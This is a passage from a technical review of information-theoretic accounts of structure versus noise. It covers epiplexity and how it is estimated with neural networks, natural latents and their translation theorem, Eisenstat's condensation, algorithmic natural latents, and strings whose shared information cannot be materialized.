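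Their own measure, epiplexity, applies to a random variable X instead of a single string. The permitted models are programs that can do two things within a time limit T: draw samples from a probability distribution, and compute the probability of any given string. The clocked machine fails this test if secure generators exist. Feeding it random programs is a quick way to draw samples, but computing a string's probability quickly would expose pseudorandom outputs, which are far more probable under this distribution than typical strings are. Among the permitted programs, let P* be the one that minimises

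|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and E is the average over X. If there is a tie, the shortest program wins. The epiplexity of X is |P*|, and its time-bounded entropy is E[log 1/P*(X)]. These correspond to the model and the noise in a two-part description. For a uniformly random string of n bits, the epiplexity is a constant and the entropy is about n. The same holds for the output of a pseudorandom generator, up to a negligible term.

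The theorems guarantee only a small amount of this kind of structure. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that some random variables on n-bit strings have epiplexity at least on the order of log n, using a counting argument that does not identify those variables. They call this amount very modest, and it is no larger than the error terms that made simple models unreliable in the unrestricted theory. The evidence that real data contain large amounts of structure therefore comes from measurement.

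### Measuring epiplexity with neural networks

Since nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as models. Counting the bits in a network's weights would overstate what it has learned, because a large network may have learned very little. They instead estimate the length of a description of the training process that produced the network.

The simpler estimate, from prequential coding, adds up how far the network's loss at each training step exceeds the final network's loss. The loss is the number of bits the network needs to encode each new piece of training data. On a graph, the sum is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. This area is small for random data, where the loss never falls, and for very simple data, where it falls at once. It is large if the network keeps improving for a long time. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge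 that the estimate is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and because no theorem guarantees that a program of the estimated length exists and runs within the time limit.

Their more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a student network on examples generated by a teacher network. Describing each example takes about as many bits as the divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's, so adding these up gives the length of an actual program for the student. Requential coding usually takes two to ten times as long as the simpler method, whose estimates tend to be several times larger, but the two rank datasets similarly. With either method, the researchers look for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest two-part description within a fixed computing budget.

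They tested the measure on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change step by step. A rule of eight bits determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The networks had to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead, and the dataset had 100 million tokens (the units in which a network reads data). The three rules tested are equally simple for an observer with unlimited computing power, but the networks' results differed. Under rule 15, the networks soon predicted perfectly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was maximal and there was almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high.

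In a further experiment, networks with different computing budgets predicted the state of rule 54 after 64 steps. Some predicted the final row directly, and others wrote out 16 states, one for every four steps. With small budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter two-part description. Their epiplexity at first rose with the budget, probably because they were learning how recurring patterns move and collide. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks did better and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these networks had enough computing power to apply the simple rule repeatedly and did not have to learn the patterns.

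Finzi and colleagues compared three kinds of natural data: web text, chess games and small images. They used five billion tokens of each, networks of up to 160 million parameters, and a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, and over 99 per cent of the information in the images was random. They also derived a formula for larger datasets from published measurements of how loss falls as networks and datasets grow. For a trillion tokens and unlimited computing power, the formula gives about 90 billion bits of structure for language, roughly 3 per cent of the total, and about 5 billion for images of 32 by 32 pixels. The image figure rises to about 14 billion if a learned code first translates the images into a more compact vocabulary, so the estimate depends considerably on the encoding.

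Epiplexity and entropy also depend on the order of the data. Both were higher when the chess records gave the final board position before the moves than when the moves came first, except at small computing budgets. In the unrestricted theory, the order makes almost no difference to the total information. After further training, networks that had seen the board first did about as well on chess puzzles as those that had seen the moves first, and clearly better at judging who was ahead. Finzi and colleagues stress, however, that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a network learns will help with any particular task.

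They also discuss a related proposal by Gintare Dziugaite and Daniel Roy (2025), which measures the complexity of data by the size of the smallest model that predicts nearly as well as possible. That measure requires only that such a model exist, whereas epiplexity also accounts for the computation needed to obtain it.

### The price of these limits

All these repairs make the division into structure and noise depend on something besides the data, whether a family of models, a distortion measure or a time limit. Finzi and colleagues accept this and treat dependence on the observer as an essential property of information. For example, an encrypted message is noise to someone without the key.

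Epiplexity depends on the observer's prior knowledge as well as its computing power. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, considers a program that simulates financial crises. A risk model can learn much about how crises develop from the program's output, but if the model also receives the program's code, the epiplexity of the output can fall sharply.

The argument for such limits is that real observers share them. Finzi and colleagues concede that a much simpler program might describe natural data by simulating the laws of physics that produced it. But that program would probably need more computation than any physically realisable observer could perform, so for practical purposes they treat natural data as having high epiplexity. This is a good reason to ignore what only an unlimited observer could find, such as the seed among 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. It is less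 helpful when two real observers have different computing budgets, because the structure in rule 54 collapsed within a range of budgets that the researchers could test themselves. They regard that collapse as unusual and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in natural data. Even then, the observer with the larger budget would count as structure some of what the other counts as noise.

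## Structure as what several parts of the world share

Two observers with different computing resources can disagree about the structure of a single string. *Natural Latents*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, considers two observers who make the same predictions about several parts of the world but may think in different terms. It gives conditions under which one observer's term must be translatable into the other's terms.

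### When one model translates into another

Two observers, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same observable variables X₁ and X₂, such as the states of two chunks of gas. Their models assign the same probability to every combination of values. Each model also contains latent variables, such as a temperature, that nobody observes directly but that explain why the observables are related. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that theories can agree in all their predictions but have radically different internal structures, so Alice's latents might have no counterparts among Bob's.

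In practice, though, people's concepts seem to match. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it. Scientific concepts can also survive a change of theory, as Newtonian gravity does as a limiting case of general relativity. Wentworth and Lorell ask what Alice's latent must be like for her to be sure it is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses.

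The answer uses two conditions on a latent L. They involve the conditional entropy H(L|X), the average number of bits needed to specify L once X is known.

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given L, so everything the parts share goes through L. The error is I(X₁;X₂|L), the number of bits that the parts still share, on average, when L is known.
- **Redundancy:** each part on its own determines L. The error is the larger of H(L|X₁) and H(L|X₂).

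A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Bob's latent only has to satisfy mediation, which is required because a model that doesn't fully explain the connection between the parts is incomplete.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small, exact example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of several words is then drawn at random from that topic's two words, cat and dog or hammer and saw. The topic is a natural latent over the words, because each word reveals it and the words are independent given the topic. The first word is a mediator but isn't redundant, because the second word doesn't reveal whether the first was cat or dog. A constant is redundant, because its value is already known, but it isn't a mediator.

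### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if a latent L mediates between X₁ and X₂, and X₁ and X₂ each determine a second latent L′, then L determines L′.

Since each part determines L′, we can write L′ = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. Then

H(L′|L) = I(f(X₁);g(X₂)|L) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|L) = 0.

The first step holds because the information a variable shares with itself is its entropy. The inequality holds because applying a function to each part cannot increase the information they share. Intuitively, both parts contain L′ in full, so any uncertainty about L′ that remained after learning L would be information the parts still share, but mediation means they share none given L.

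The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose X₁ determines L′ except for ε₁ bits, and X₂ determines it except for ε₂ bits. Then

H(L′|L) ≤ I(L′;X₁|L) + ε₁ ≤ I(X₁;X₂|L) + ε₂ + ε₁.

For the first inequality, we split the missing information about L′ into the part that X₁ would supply and the part that would still be missing, which is at most ε₁ bits. For the second, we replace L′ with X₂, which can lower the information shared with X₁ by at most ε₂ bits because X₂ contains all but ε₂ bits of L′. If neither redundancy error exceeds ε, the bound is the mediation error plus 2ε, as in the paper.

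Let L be a natural latent. Since L is redundant, every other mediator determines it, so L is the smallest mediator. Since L is also a mediator, it determines every other redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other and differ only in their labels, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If all their errors are at most ε, each leaves at most 3ε bits of the other undetermined.

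Unlike the near-uniqueness theorem for minimal models, this bound has no logarithmic error term, so it can guarantee agreement about a one-bit latent, such as the topic in Kirchner's example. The near-uniqueness theorem guarantees nothing even about the 13-bit model of the coin sequence.

The guarantee applies to Bob's latent as a whole. If Bob explains the gas by tracking every molecule between the two chunks, the theorem implies that the temperature is a function of that full record. Bob may still have no separate variable for temperature, and the function may be hard to compute.

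Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect many systems to represent natural latents. A system that predicts one part from another through a narrow channel benefits from sending the smallest mediator, which is the natural latent. A system that must reason reliably when individual inputs fail benefits from tracking redundant information, and the natural latent is the largest redundant variable. Both reasons are intuitions about optimised systems, not theorems.

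### Why Alice needs redundancy

*Natural Latents* also proves a converse. If Alice's latent mediates, and she can guarantee that it is a function of any mediator Bob might use, then her latent must be natural.

The proof uses the fact that X₁ is itself a mediator, since once X₁ is known, it has no remaining uncertainty to share with X₂. Bob may therefore use X₁ as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, her latent must also be a function of X₂, and together these two facts are the redundancy condition. If the guarantee allows an error of ε bits, redundancy holds to within ε bits.

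The Bob in this proof has memorised a whole part of the world. An observer with limited memory could not memorise a chunk of gas, so a weaker condition might be enough for Alice to be understood by the observers she is likely to meet. The converse shows only that redundancy is necessary if we place no further limits on Bob.

### When a natural latent exists

Not every pair of parts has a natural latent. In the exact case, redundancy requires a deterministic constraint between the parts, meaning that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1 for some functions f₁ and f₂. Mediation requires the parts to be independent given the shared value of these functions. An exact natural latent exists if and only if both conditions hold for some f₁ and f₂.

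We can picture this as a table with a row for each value of X₁, a column for each value of X₂, and the probability of each combination in the cells. With the rows and columns in a suitable order, the nonzero probabilities must fall into separate blocks, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent within each block. The natural latent is then which block the combination falls in. For two of Kirchner's words, one block contains the four combinations of cat and dog, and the other contains the four combinations of hammer and saw. If every cell has a nonzero probability, there is only one block, so the only candidate is a constant, which works only if X₁ and X₂ are independent.

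A little noise can therefore rule out an exact natural latent. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and let X₂ be a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten. The two share about 0.53 bits of information, but every combination of values is possible, so only a constant latent can be determined exactly from either variable alone. A constant leaves all 0.53 bits unexplained. Using X₁ as the latent satisfies mediation, but X₂ alone leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it.

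If the parts are larger, and each contains a thousand such noisy copies of the same original toss, a majority vote within either part almost always recovers the toss. The errors in the copies are also independent given the original toss, so the toss is very nearly a natural latent.

A gas at equilibrium in a closed container works similarly. We may not know its temperature at first, but we can estimate it very precisely from any chunk with enough molecules. The estimates from different chunks almost always agree closely, which gives an approximate deterministic constraint. Chaotic motion destroys the other correlations between chunks that are not too close together, so their detailed states are approximately independent given the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the temperature, or something equivalent to it, is an approximate natural latent over the chunks.

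The parts can also be states of one system at different times. Suppose a system changes at random from step to step, and after T steps one component of its state is almost certainly unchanged while the rest is thoroughly scrambled. The unchanged component is then an approximate natural latent between the first and last states.

### Two batches of 1,000 coin flips

In the paper's numerical example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and calculates the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

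The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator between the batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch usually has the same median. By the paper's calculation, someone who sees only the second batch is missing 0.058 bits of information about the first batch's median on average.

A rough estimate explains this figure. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias is that close to one half. This happens with probability about 0.06, and the median is then uncertain by up to one bit.

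The theorem then bounds the uncertainty in the median given the bias at 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. The paper leaves a better bound as an exercise. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so ε₁ is zero, and the inequality with separate errors bounds the uncertainty at 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The median is still far from being a natural latent, because it accounts for less than one of the about 3.9 bits that the two batches share.

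The bias itself is a better candidate, as the paper suggests for a die. It splits 1,000 rolls into two parts of 500, because both halves give approximately the same estimate of the bias. Splitting them into 1,000 single rolls would make the proven bound poor, since it grows with the number of parts.

But similar estimates don't guarantee a small redundancy error. An exact bias has infinitely many digits, and no finite number of flips determines them all, so we have to round it. Suppose we record only which tenth of the interval from 0 to 1 contains the bias of Carol's coin. Each batch then leaves about 0.3 bits of the latent undetermined, because when the bias is near a boundary, the batch may not show which side it is on. Even when we know the tenth, the batches still share about 1 bit, because they agree on roughly where in that tenth the bias lies. Narrower ranges reduce the mediation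 error but increase the redundancy error.

This trade-off remains with longer batches. They allow narrower ranges, but if we narrow the ranges in proportion to the precision of the estimates, both errors stay about the same. The shared information still grows by about half a bit each time the batch length doubles. For chunks of gas with 10²⁰ molecules each, the same reasoning gives roughly thirty shared bits and an error of around one bit. Alice and Bob would then agree about the temperature to many digits, but might round the last one differently.

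An earlier version of the theory avoided rounding by using a weaker redundancy condition. It required only that, once we know one part, the other adds no information about the latent. The exact bias of Carol's coin misses this condition by about half a bit, since a second batch makes the estimate more precise. According to *Natural Latents*, such "stochastic" latents gave much less satisfying guarantees of translation, and every result needed an awkward caveat.

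The 2025 theory changed to latents that the parts determine after Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that a stochastic natural latent always implies a deterministic one. They presented it in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". A supporting result later turned out to be invalid, and a post with the same title plus "Redux" followed in August 2026. The translation theorem and its converse do not depend on this claim, but the claim affects how widely they apply. Stochastic latents are relatively easy to look for in data, because each of the three variables X₁, X₂ and L mediates between the other two.

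### Concepts that no single part reveals

Many ordinary concepts fail the redundancy condition if we choose the parts in the obvious way. The state of a single atom in a dog is also consistent with a cat or an elephant, because the information that this is a dog lies in how the atoms are arranged. Larger parts help in this case, since a fragment of DNA identifies the species. They may not help with a precisely engineered machine, where the position of one arm could be consistent with several activities of the whole.

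One response is to choose the parts differently. In a film of a dog, each frame shows that the animal is a dog, so this fact is redundant over the frames. For the general properties of dogs, the parts can be two groups of several thousand dogs each. A single dog may have three legs, but either group shows that dogs usually have four. These choices make particular concepts redundant over the parts, but they don't explain how a concept can depend on the arrangement of parts that individually reveal almost nothing about it.

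Wentworth accepts that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions. A weaker condition in the theory requires only that we can recover the latent after removing any one part. Wentworth considers this too weak, because we could still recognise a dog after removing far more than one atom. The right condition might be that we can recover the latent from most random selections of, say, 2 per cent of the atoms.

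Information can be split among parts so that small groups of them reveal nothing, so the obvious way to state this fails. For example, let A be a random bit, and let B equal A if a secret bit is 0 and the opposite of A if it is 1. A and B each look like a coin toss, but together they reveal the secret. More elaborate versions spread a secret over many variables so that any 2 per cent of them reveal it and any smaller group reveals nothing. Wentworth notes that these constructions need individual variables with exponentially large entropy, so a limit on the size of each variable might exclude them. Such a limit is a proposal for further work, so the theorem does not yet cover the dog as an arrangement of atoms.

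Mediation is also hard to satisfy. Knowing that something is a dog does not make its parts independent, because brown fur on one side still makes brown fur on the other more likely. To make them independent, a single latent would have to include the coat colour, breed, posture and everything else that any two parts share, even though many of these facts concern only some of the parts.

### Condensation

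Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, uses many latents instead of one. Each latent has a scope, the set of parts it is about. A fact about a whole dog has a larger scope than a fact about one patch of its fur.

Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with an information desk whose clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook with at least one matching tag, and the goal is to fetch as little text in total as possible. If two answers both depend on differential equations, that material should go in a separate notebook with both tags, so that the clerk doesn't fetch it twice for a visitor who asks both questions.

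Ordinary compression minimises the length of the whole record and may mix information about different parts together. Condensation requires an efficient description of every set of parts, so each piece of shared information must be stored in a latent with the right scope. The description length for a set A of parts is the total entropy of all latents whose scope overlaps A, counting only the bits in each latent that latents with larger scopes do not already supply. This length is at least the entropy of the parts in A, because the latents must be enough to reconstruct them. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set A.

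In Kirchner's example with three words, there are four bits of information: one for the topic and one for the choice within each pair of words. Kirchner compares three ways of filing them:

- If each word has its own two-bit file, a question about the first two words costs 4 bits. Their joint entropy is only 3 bits, because both files contain the topic.
- If the topic has all three words as its scope and each remaining bit has its own word, every question costs exactly its entropy. This is a perfect condensation.
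- If the topic has only the second and third words as its scope, the file for the first word must contain the topic again. A question about the first two words then costs 4 bits.

Now suppose a second coin decides whether the first two words appear in capitals. There is no longer a natural latent over all three words, because it would have to include the capitalization to mediate between the first two words, and the third word does not reveal the capitalization. A perfect condensation still exists, in which the scope of the topic is all three words and the scope of the capitalization is the first two.

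Eisenstat proves an agreement theorem for condensations. If two perfect condensations describe the same parts, then for every scope, the latents with that scope or a larger one contain the same information in both. The two condensations may divide this information differently among the larger scopes. An approximate version of the theorem covers nearly perfect condensations.

Results from 2026 connect natural latents and condensation. A natural latent gives a condensation if we assign it to all the parts and assign the remaining information in each part to that part alone. Conversely, we can take any group of parts in a condensation and collect all the latents that are about at least two of them. Together, these latents mediate between the parts, and we can recover them after removing any one part. They satisfy the full redundancy condition if no information is shared by only some of the parts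 in the group. The uniqueness of natural latents is then a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem.

According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective because it suggests that there is a universally correct way to represent things. Eisenstat wants to explain what different agents have in common without assuming that such a way exists. Demski replies that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this difference, because it also gives conditions under which there is one correct set of latents, up to relabelling.

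Those conditions can fail, and Demski notes that some data have no condensation that is even approximately perfect. One example is two independent coin tosses and a third bit that records whether they differ. Any two of these bits are independent, so a latent that each of two bits determines on its own contains no information. Each bit must therefore have its own file, and answering a question about all three requires reading 3 bits, although their joint entropy is only 2. As with the dog's atoms, the connection appears only when we look at all the parts together.

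Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) relaxes the requirement that each part in a latent's scope reveal it on its own. In an almost perfect condensation, any large enough number of those parts must together reveal the latent. The number of latents must also be limited, and dependence between latents must go almost entirely through those with larger scopes.

In Eisenstat's example, the latents are the biases of several dice, and each observation could be the sum of two rolls from different dice. One sum gives very little information about either bias, but if each die contributes to many sums, its bias can be inferred from enough of them. The relaxed condition comes close to what Wentworth wanted for the dog, although it counts parts without regard to their arrangement. Eisenstat points out that many colour samples from one spot give less information about the shape of a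 region than the same number spread across it, and suggests replacing the count with a condition on how well the samples cover the region.

Eisenstat describes how two almost perfect condensations should agree under these conditions, but does not give a full proof. If the scopes of different latents differ enough, the latents of the two condensations should match one to one. Otherwise, a small set of latents in one condensation should still determine each latent in the other.

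There is little evidence so far about whether real data have good condensations. Kirchner scored the concepts that standard methods extract from artificial data and from small language models. A sparse autoencoder describes data using features of which only a few are active at a time. It came 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score on artificial data with seven known shared facts, each either true or false. Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation, did better than the autoencoder when the shared fact was which of fifty words had appeared earlier. Kirchner did not test whether two representations that both score well contain the same concepts, which is the claim that matters for objectivity.

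Observers can choose different latents even when the mathematics is simple, as in a random walk, which moves one step up or down at random at each moment. The observations are the positions at all times. Given the position at any one moment, the earlier and later positions are independent, so an observer can use the position at a moment near the middle of the walk as the first latent. The observer can then keep dividing each part in the same way until the pieces are short. Another observer can choose different dividing points and explain the walk equally well.

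Most latents in one set have no exact counterpart in the other, but an observer can estimate each latent in one set fairly well from a few in the other, because the walk cannot move far between nearby moments. The two observers can therefore translate approximately between their sets. Eisenstat leaves open whether a stronger form of agreement is possible here, or in a magnet near its critical temperature, where regions of aligned atoms contain smaller regions of the same kind at every scale.

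## Natural latents without probabilities

The translation theorem in *Natural Latents* assumes that two observers assign the same probability to everything they might observe, but the customer and the bartender in the puzzle about the unfamiliar drink have only a few glasses in front of them. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, Wentworth and Lorell prove a version of the theorem for this situation, replacing random variables with strings and entropy with Kolmogorov complexity.

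### Graphs that split up a joint complexity

The proof uses graphs in which arrows connect strings. Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf developed such graphs in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) to infer causes from single objects. Statistical methods need many samples, but people also infer causes from single cases. For example, if two essays are very similar, a teacher may conclude that one student copied from the other or that both copied from a third text.

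In these graphs, arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The parents of a string are the strings with an arrow pointing directly to it. The algorithmic Markov condition requires that, once we know a string's parents, the string shares no further information with any other string except its own direct or indirect effects. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that this holds exactly when the joint complexity is a sum with one term for each string:

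K(x₁,…,xₙ) = Σ K(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ), up to a constant,

where each term takes the parents in the form of their shortest joint description. The shortest way to describe all the strings is then to describe how to produce each one from its direct causes. If L is the only parent of x₁ and x₂, for example, this becomes

K(L,x₁,x₂) = K(L) + K(x₁|L) + K(x₂|L).

To prove that the sum implies the independence condition, Janzing and Schölkopf turn complexities into probabilities by giving each combination of strings a probability proportional to 2 to the power of minus the sum. This distribution factorises along the graph, so the known theorem for random variables applies to it, and its probabilities match the complexities up to constant factors.

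The length of a common pattern is not enough to show a causal link. Suppose two people each write down the same 1,000 bits, 1100100100001111110…, which are π in binary. The string's complexity is low, so the algorithmic mutual information is low too, and both people could easily have thought of it without communicating.

Janzing and Schölkopf justify the Markov condition by deriving it from a model in which a short program computes each string from its parents and one additional input, and the additional inputs are all independent. They consider the model reasonable if computers can simulate the processes by which objects influence each other. They do not specify how much leftover shared information should count against a graph, and they compare this threshold to the arbitrary cut-off in a statistical test.

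Wentworth and Lorell instead quantify the error. They count a graph as holding to within ε bits if the sum exceeds the joint complexity by at most ε.

### Mediation and redundancy as conditions on programs

Let x₁,…,xₙ be the data and T a universal machine. Wentworth and Lorell split the program for each xᵢ into a part L, which is the same for all the strings, and a remainder pᵢ, so that T(L,pᵢ) = xᵢ. They then state the two conditions as follows:

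- **Mediation:** L and all the remainders together are within ε bits of the shortest such description of the whole data set.
- **Redundancy:** for each i, L and pᵢ together are within ε bits of the shortest such description of xᵢ alone.

Mediation counts the length of L once for the whole data set, so it favours putting everything that several strings share into L. Redundancy counts L in full for every string, so everything in L must be needed to describe each string. Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. L satisfies mediation if it is a shortest program for the whole data set and each remainder is just an index number, and an empty L satisfies redundancy.

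Consider again two strings of 1,000 bits that agree in their first half and are otherwise independent coin tosses. Only the common half satisfies both conditions:

| Choice of L | Bits for both strings (minimum 1,500) | Bits for x₂ alone (minimum 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| The common half | 500 + 500 + 500 = 1,500 | 500 + 500 = 1,000 |
| The first 600 bits of x₁ | 600 + 400 + 500 = 1,500 | 600 + 500 = 1,100 |
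| The first 300 bits of x₁ | 300 + 700 + 700 = 1,700 | 300 + 700 = 1,000 |

Mediation implies that the graph x₁ ← L → x₂ holds to within ε bits, up to a logarithmic term, because K(L) + K(x₁|L) + K(x₂|L) is at most about the combined length of L and the remainders. By the chain rule, x₁ and x₂ then share at most about ε bits given L.

Redundancy implies that each xᵢ nearly determines L. The program consisting of L and pᵢ prints xᵢ and is at most ε bits longer than K(xᵢ). By the chain rule, the program's complexity equals K(xᵢ) plus its complexity given xᵢ, so we can compute the program from xᵢ with about ε extra bits. L is part of that program, so K(L|xᵢ) is at most ε plus a logarithmic term.

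### Why a mediator yields every redundant string

The theorem is that if L mediates between x₁ and x₂ with an error of ε bits, and L′ is redundant with an error of ε′ bits, then a short program computes L′ from L. Wentworth and Lorell compare L to the only pipe connecting x₁ and x₂. If L′ appears at both ends, it must have come through the pipe.

The proof changes one graph into another and keeps track of the error:

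1. By mediation, the graph x₁ ← L → x₂ holds to within ε bits.
2. Attach a copy of L′ to each end, which gives L′ ← x₁ ← L → x₂ → L′. Each copy adds at most ε′ bits to the sum, by redundancy, and the joint complexity does not fall. The error is now at most ε + 2ε′.
3. Remove x₁ and x₂, which leaves L′ ← L → L′. Removing x₁ lowers the joint complexity by at most K(x₁|L,L′), and the chain rule shows that it lowers the sum by at least as much. The same holds for x₂, so the error does not grow, apart from logarithmic terms.
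4. The error of the last graph is K(L) + 2K(L′|L) − K(L,L′), because the second copy of L′ adds nothing to the joint complexity. By the chain rule, this equals K(L′|L).

Therefore

K(L′|L) ≤ ε + 2ε′ + O(log K(x₁,x₂)).

Wentworth and Lorell state the bound without the factor of 2, as O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)). They call a string that satisfies both conditions a natural latent, as in the probabilistic theory. We call it an algorithmic natural latent here. As before, it is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant string. Therefore, given any two algorithmic natural latents over the same data, a short program can compute either one from the other. If the observers use different machines, the error also includes the length of the program that simulates one machine on the other.

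The conclusion holds for the observers' particular strings, not just on average. However, it has the logarithmic error term that the probabilistic theorem avoided, so for long strings it guarantees nothing about a ten-bit latent. Agreement on such a small latent is trivial in this sense anyway, because a ten-bit program can contain it. A short program may also take extremely long to run, so the theorem does not guarantee that either observer could carry out the translation in practice.

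The proof uses mediation only to obtain the first graph, and that graph is a weaker requirement than the condition on program lengths. If Bob's latent also contains 1,000 unrelated coin tosses, his description of the data is 1,000 bits too long and fails the condition. But the graph still holds, and Alice's latent can still be computed from his.

### The customer and the bartender

Wentworth and Lorell simplify the bar example by assuming that the customer and the bartender use the same machine, have the same general knowledge of bars, and have already divided the scene into individual drinks, x₁ to xₙ. They call this last assumption their "most egregious simplification".

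Suppose first that the bar serves only vodka. The customer and the bartender each look for an algorithmic natural latent over the glasses. The customer finds L, and the bartender finds L′. The bartender then prepares a new glass, modeled as running L′ with a fresh random remainder, so L′ is also a natural latent over the enlarged set of glasses. Since L and L′ are computable from each other, L is a natural latent over the enlarged set too. The new glass therefore fits the customer's description as well as the old ones did.

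With several types of drink, the customer and the bartender could fail by sorting them differently. If the customer sorts by colour and the bartender by alcohol content, the customer may point at a blue drink and receive a pink one of the same strength. To avoid this, both look for a way to divide the drinks into groups so that each group has a non-trivial natural latent and different groups share no information. In one example with eight drinks, the first, second, fifth and seventh have one latent, the third and fourth have another, and the sixth and eighth have a third.

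If such a division exists, it is unique. Two drinks in the same group both determine the group's latent, so they share information, and two drinks in different groups share none. The customer and the bartender can therefore find the groups by checking which drinks share information. The theorem then ensures that their latents for each group are equivalent. When the customer points at the seventh drink, the bartender can prepare another drink from the same latent.

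Real drinks rarely divide this neatly. All of them are liquids in containers, so any two share some information. An algorithmic natural latent over a group must also be one for every pair in the group, so no two drinks can share anything that the others lack. If two of five beer glasses carry the same elaborate brewery emblem, the five have no natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell answer that both observers have much background knowledge, which the machine can consult without adding to the description length. Someone who already knows the emblem needs only a few bits to say which glasses carry it, and no bits to describe what all liquids have in common. Each observer must use only knowledge that they expect the other to have. Wentworth and Lorell guess that natural latents also organise most of this knowledge, so that observers can coordinate on it in the same way. A reviewer of the post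 found the overall argument fairly compelling but thought that this appeal to background knowledge needed further justification.

Janzing and Schölkopf had made a similar point about genomes. The genomes of two unrelated people share much information because both are human. If we describe both in a code adapted to the human genome, this information disappears from the comparison, and any similarity that remains may point to more recent common ancestors. They conclude that whether two objects have a causal link depends on the background information we assume.

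Wentworth and Lorell do not work out how approximation affects the division into groups. If two beers share 300 bits and a beer and a lemonade share 40, the observers have to agree on whether to treat 40 bits as zero. The latents are less sensitive to approximation than the grouping is, because the uniqueness proof works with any two members of a group. A few misclassified drinks therefore do little harm if the groups are large.

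### A proposed construction

The same reviewer pointed out that the post contains no rigorous examples of algorithmic natural latents and no proof that they exist. The reviewer also thought that the theory was close to sophistication, and proposed a construction with similar ingredients. Choose a complex program L that halts on every input, and long random strings r₁,…,rₙ. Then set

xᵢ = T(L, rᵢ).

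The reviewer expected that L would, with high probability, be a natural latent over the xᵢ, but was not certain.

Neither the post nor the review checks this construction, but the definitions are enough to check it. Given L, each xᵢ is computed from its own independent random input. Computation cannot make independent strings share information, so the graph with L as the parent of every xᵢ holds.

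However, redundancy can fail. Suppose L consists of an instruction to copy the input, followed by 1,000 random bits that the program never reads. L halts on every input and has a complexity of over 1,000 bits, but each xᵢ equals rᵢ. The outputs share no information with each other and contain none about L, so their natural latent is the empty string. The construction must therefore also require that a short program can recover L from each xᵢ alone. L then satisfies both conditions for a natural latent.

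An example that Janzing and Schölkopf use for another purpose passes this test. Let c be a random string of 1,000 bits. Each bit of c selects one of two coins, one landing heads 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. We toss the row of 1,000 selected coins 100 times and record the results as a string x of 100,000 bits. We then repeat the tosses with the same c to get a second string y.

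Each coin's more frequent result identifies which of the two coins it is, so either record almost certainly determines c. The records are also independent given c, so c is an algorithmic natural latent. Each record has a complexity of about 47,900 bits and the pair has about 94,800, so the records share about 1,000 bits, which is the length of c.

Janzing and Schölkopf use the example to show that Shannon and algorithmic mutual information can differ. If we treat c as a fixed part of the probability distribution, x and y are independent random variables, and their Shannon mutual information is zero. This latent appears in the probabilistic theory only if the observers are uncertain about c and include that uncertainty in the distribution. In the algorithmic theory, a description of the records has to include c whether or not the observers are uncertain about it.

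### A point and a line through it

Two strings can share a lot of information without having an algorithmic natural latent. Muchnik (1998), in *On common information*, credits his father, A. A. Muchnik, with asking whether one can always "materialize" the information two strings share as a string that contains all of it and whose complexity equals the amount shared. Péter Gács and János Körner had shown in 1973, using probabilistic methods, that this is not always possible, and the 1998 paper gives a simpler proof based on complexity. Romashchenko (2000), in *Pairs of Words with Nonmaterializable Mutual Information*, improved the estimate of how much shared information one can extract from Gács and Körner's strings and found another way to construct such pairs.

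The clearest example comes from geometry. Take a finite field with 2ⁿ elements, a number system where we can add, subtract, multiply and divide as usual. A point (u,v) in the plane over this field takes 2n bits, n for each coordinate. A line v = au + b also takes 2n bits, n for the slope a and n for the intercept b. Suppose we choose a line at random and then a random point on it. Given the line, the point takes only n more bits, because u determines v. The pair therefore has complexity 3n, so the point and the line share 2n + 2n − 3n = n bits. For n = 5,000, each takes 10,000 bits, and they share 5,000.

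Yet no string contains those 5,000 bits in a form that both the point and the line determine. Chernov, Muchnik and colleagues, in *Upper semi-lattice of binary strings*, prove that for every string z,

K(z) ≤ 2K(z|point) + 2K(z|line) + O(log n).

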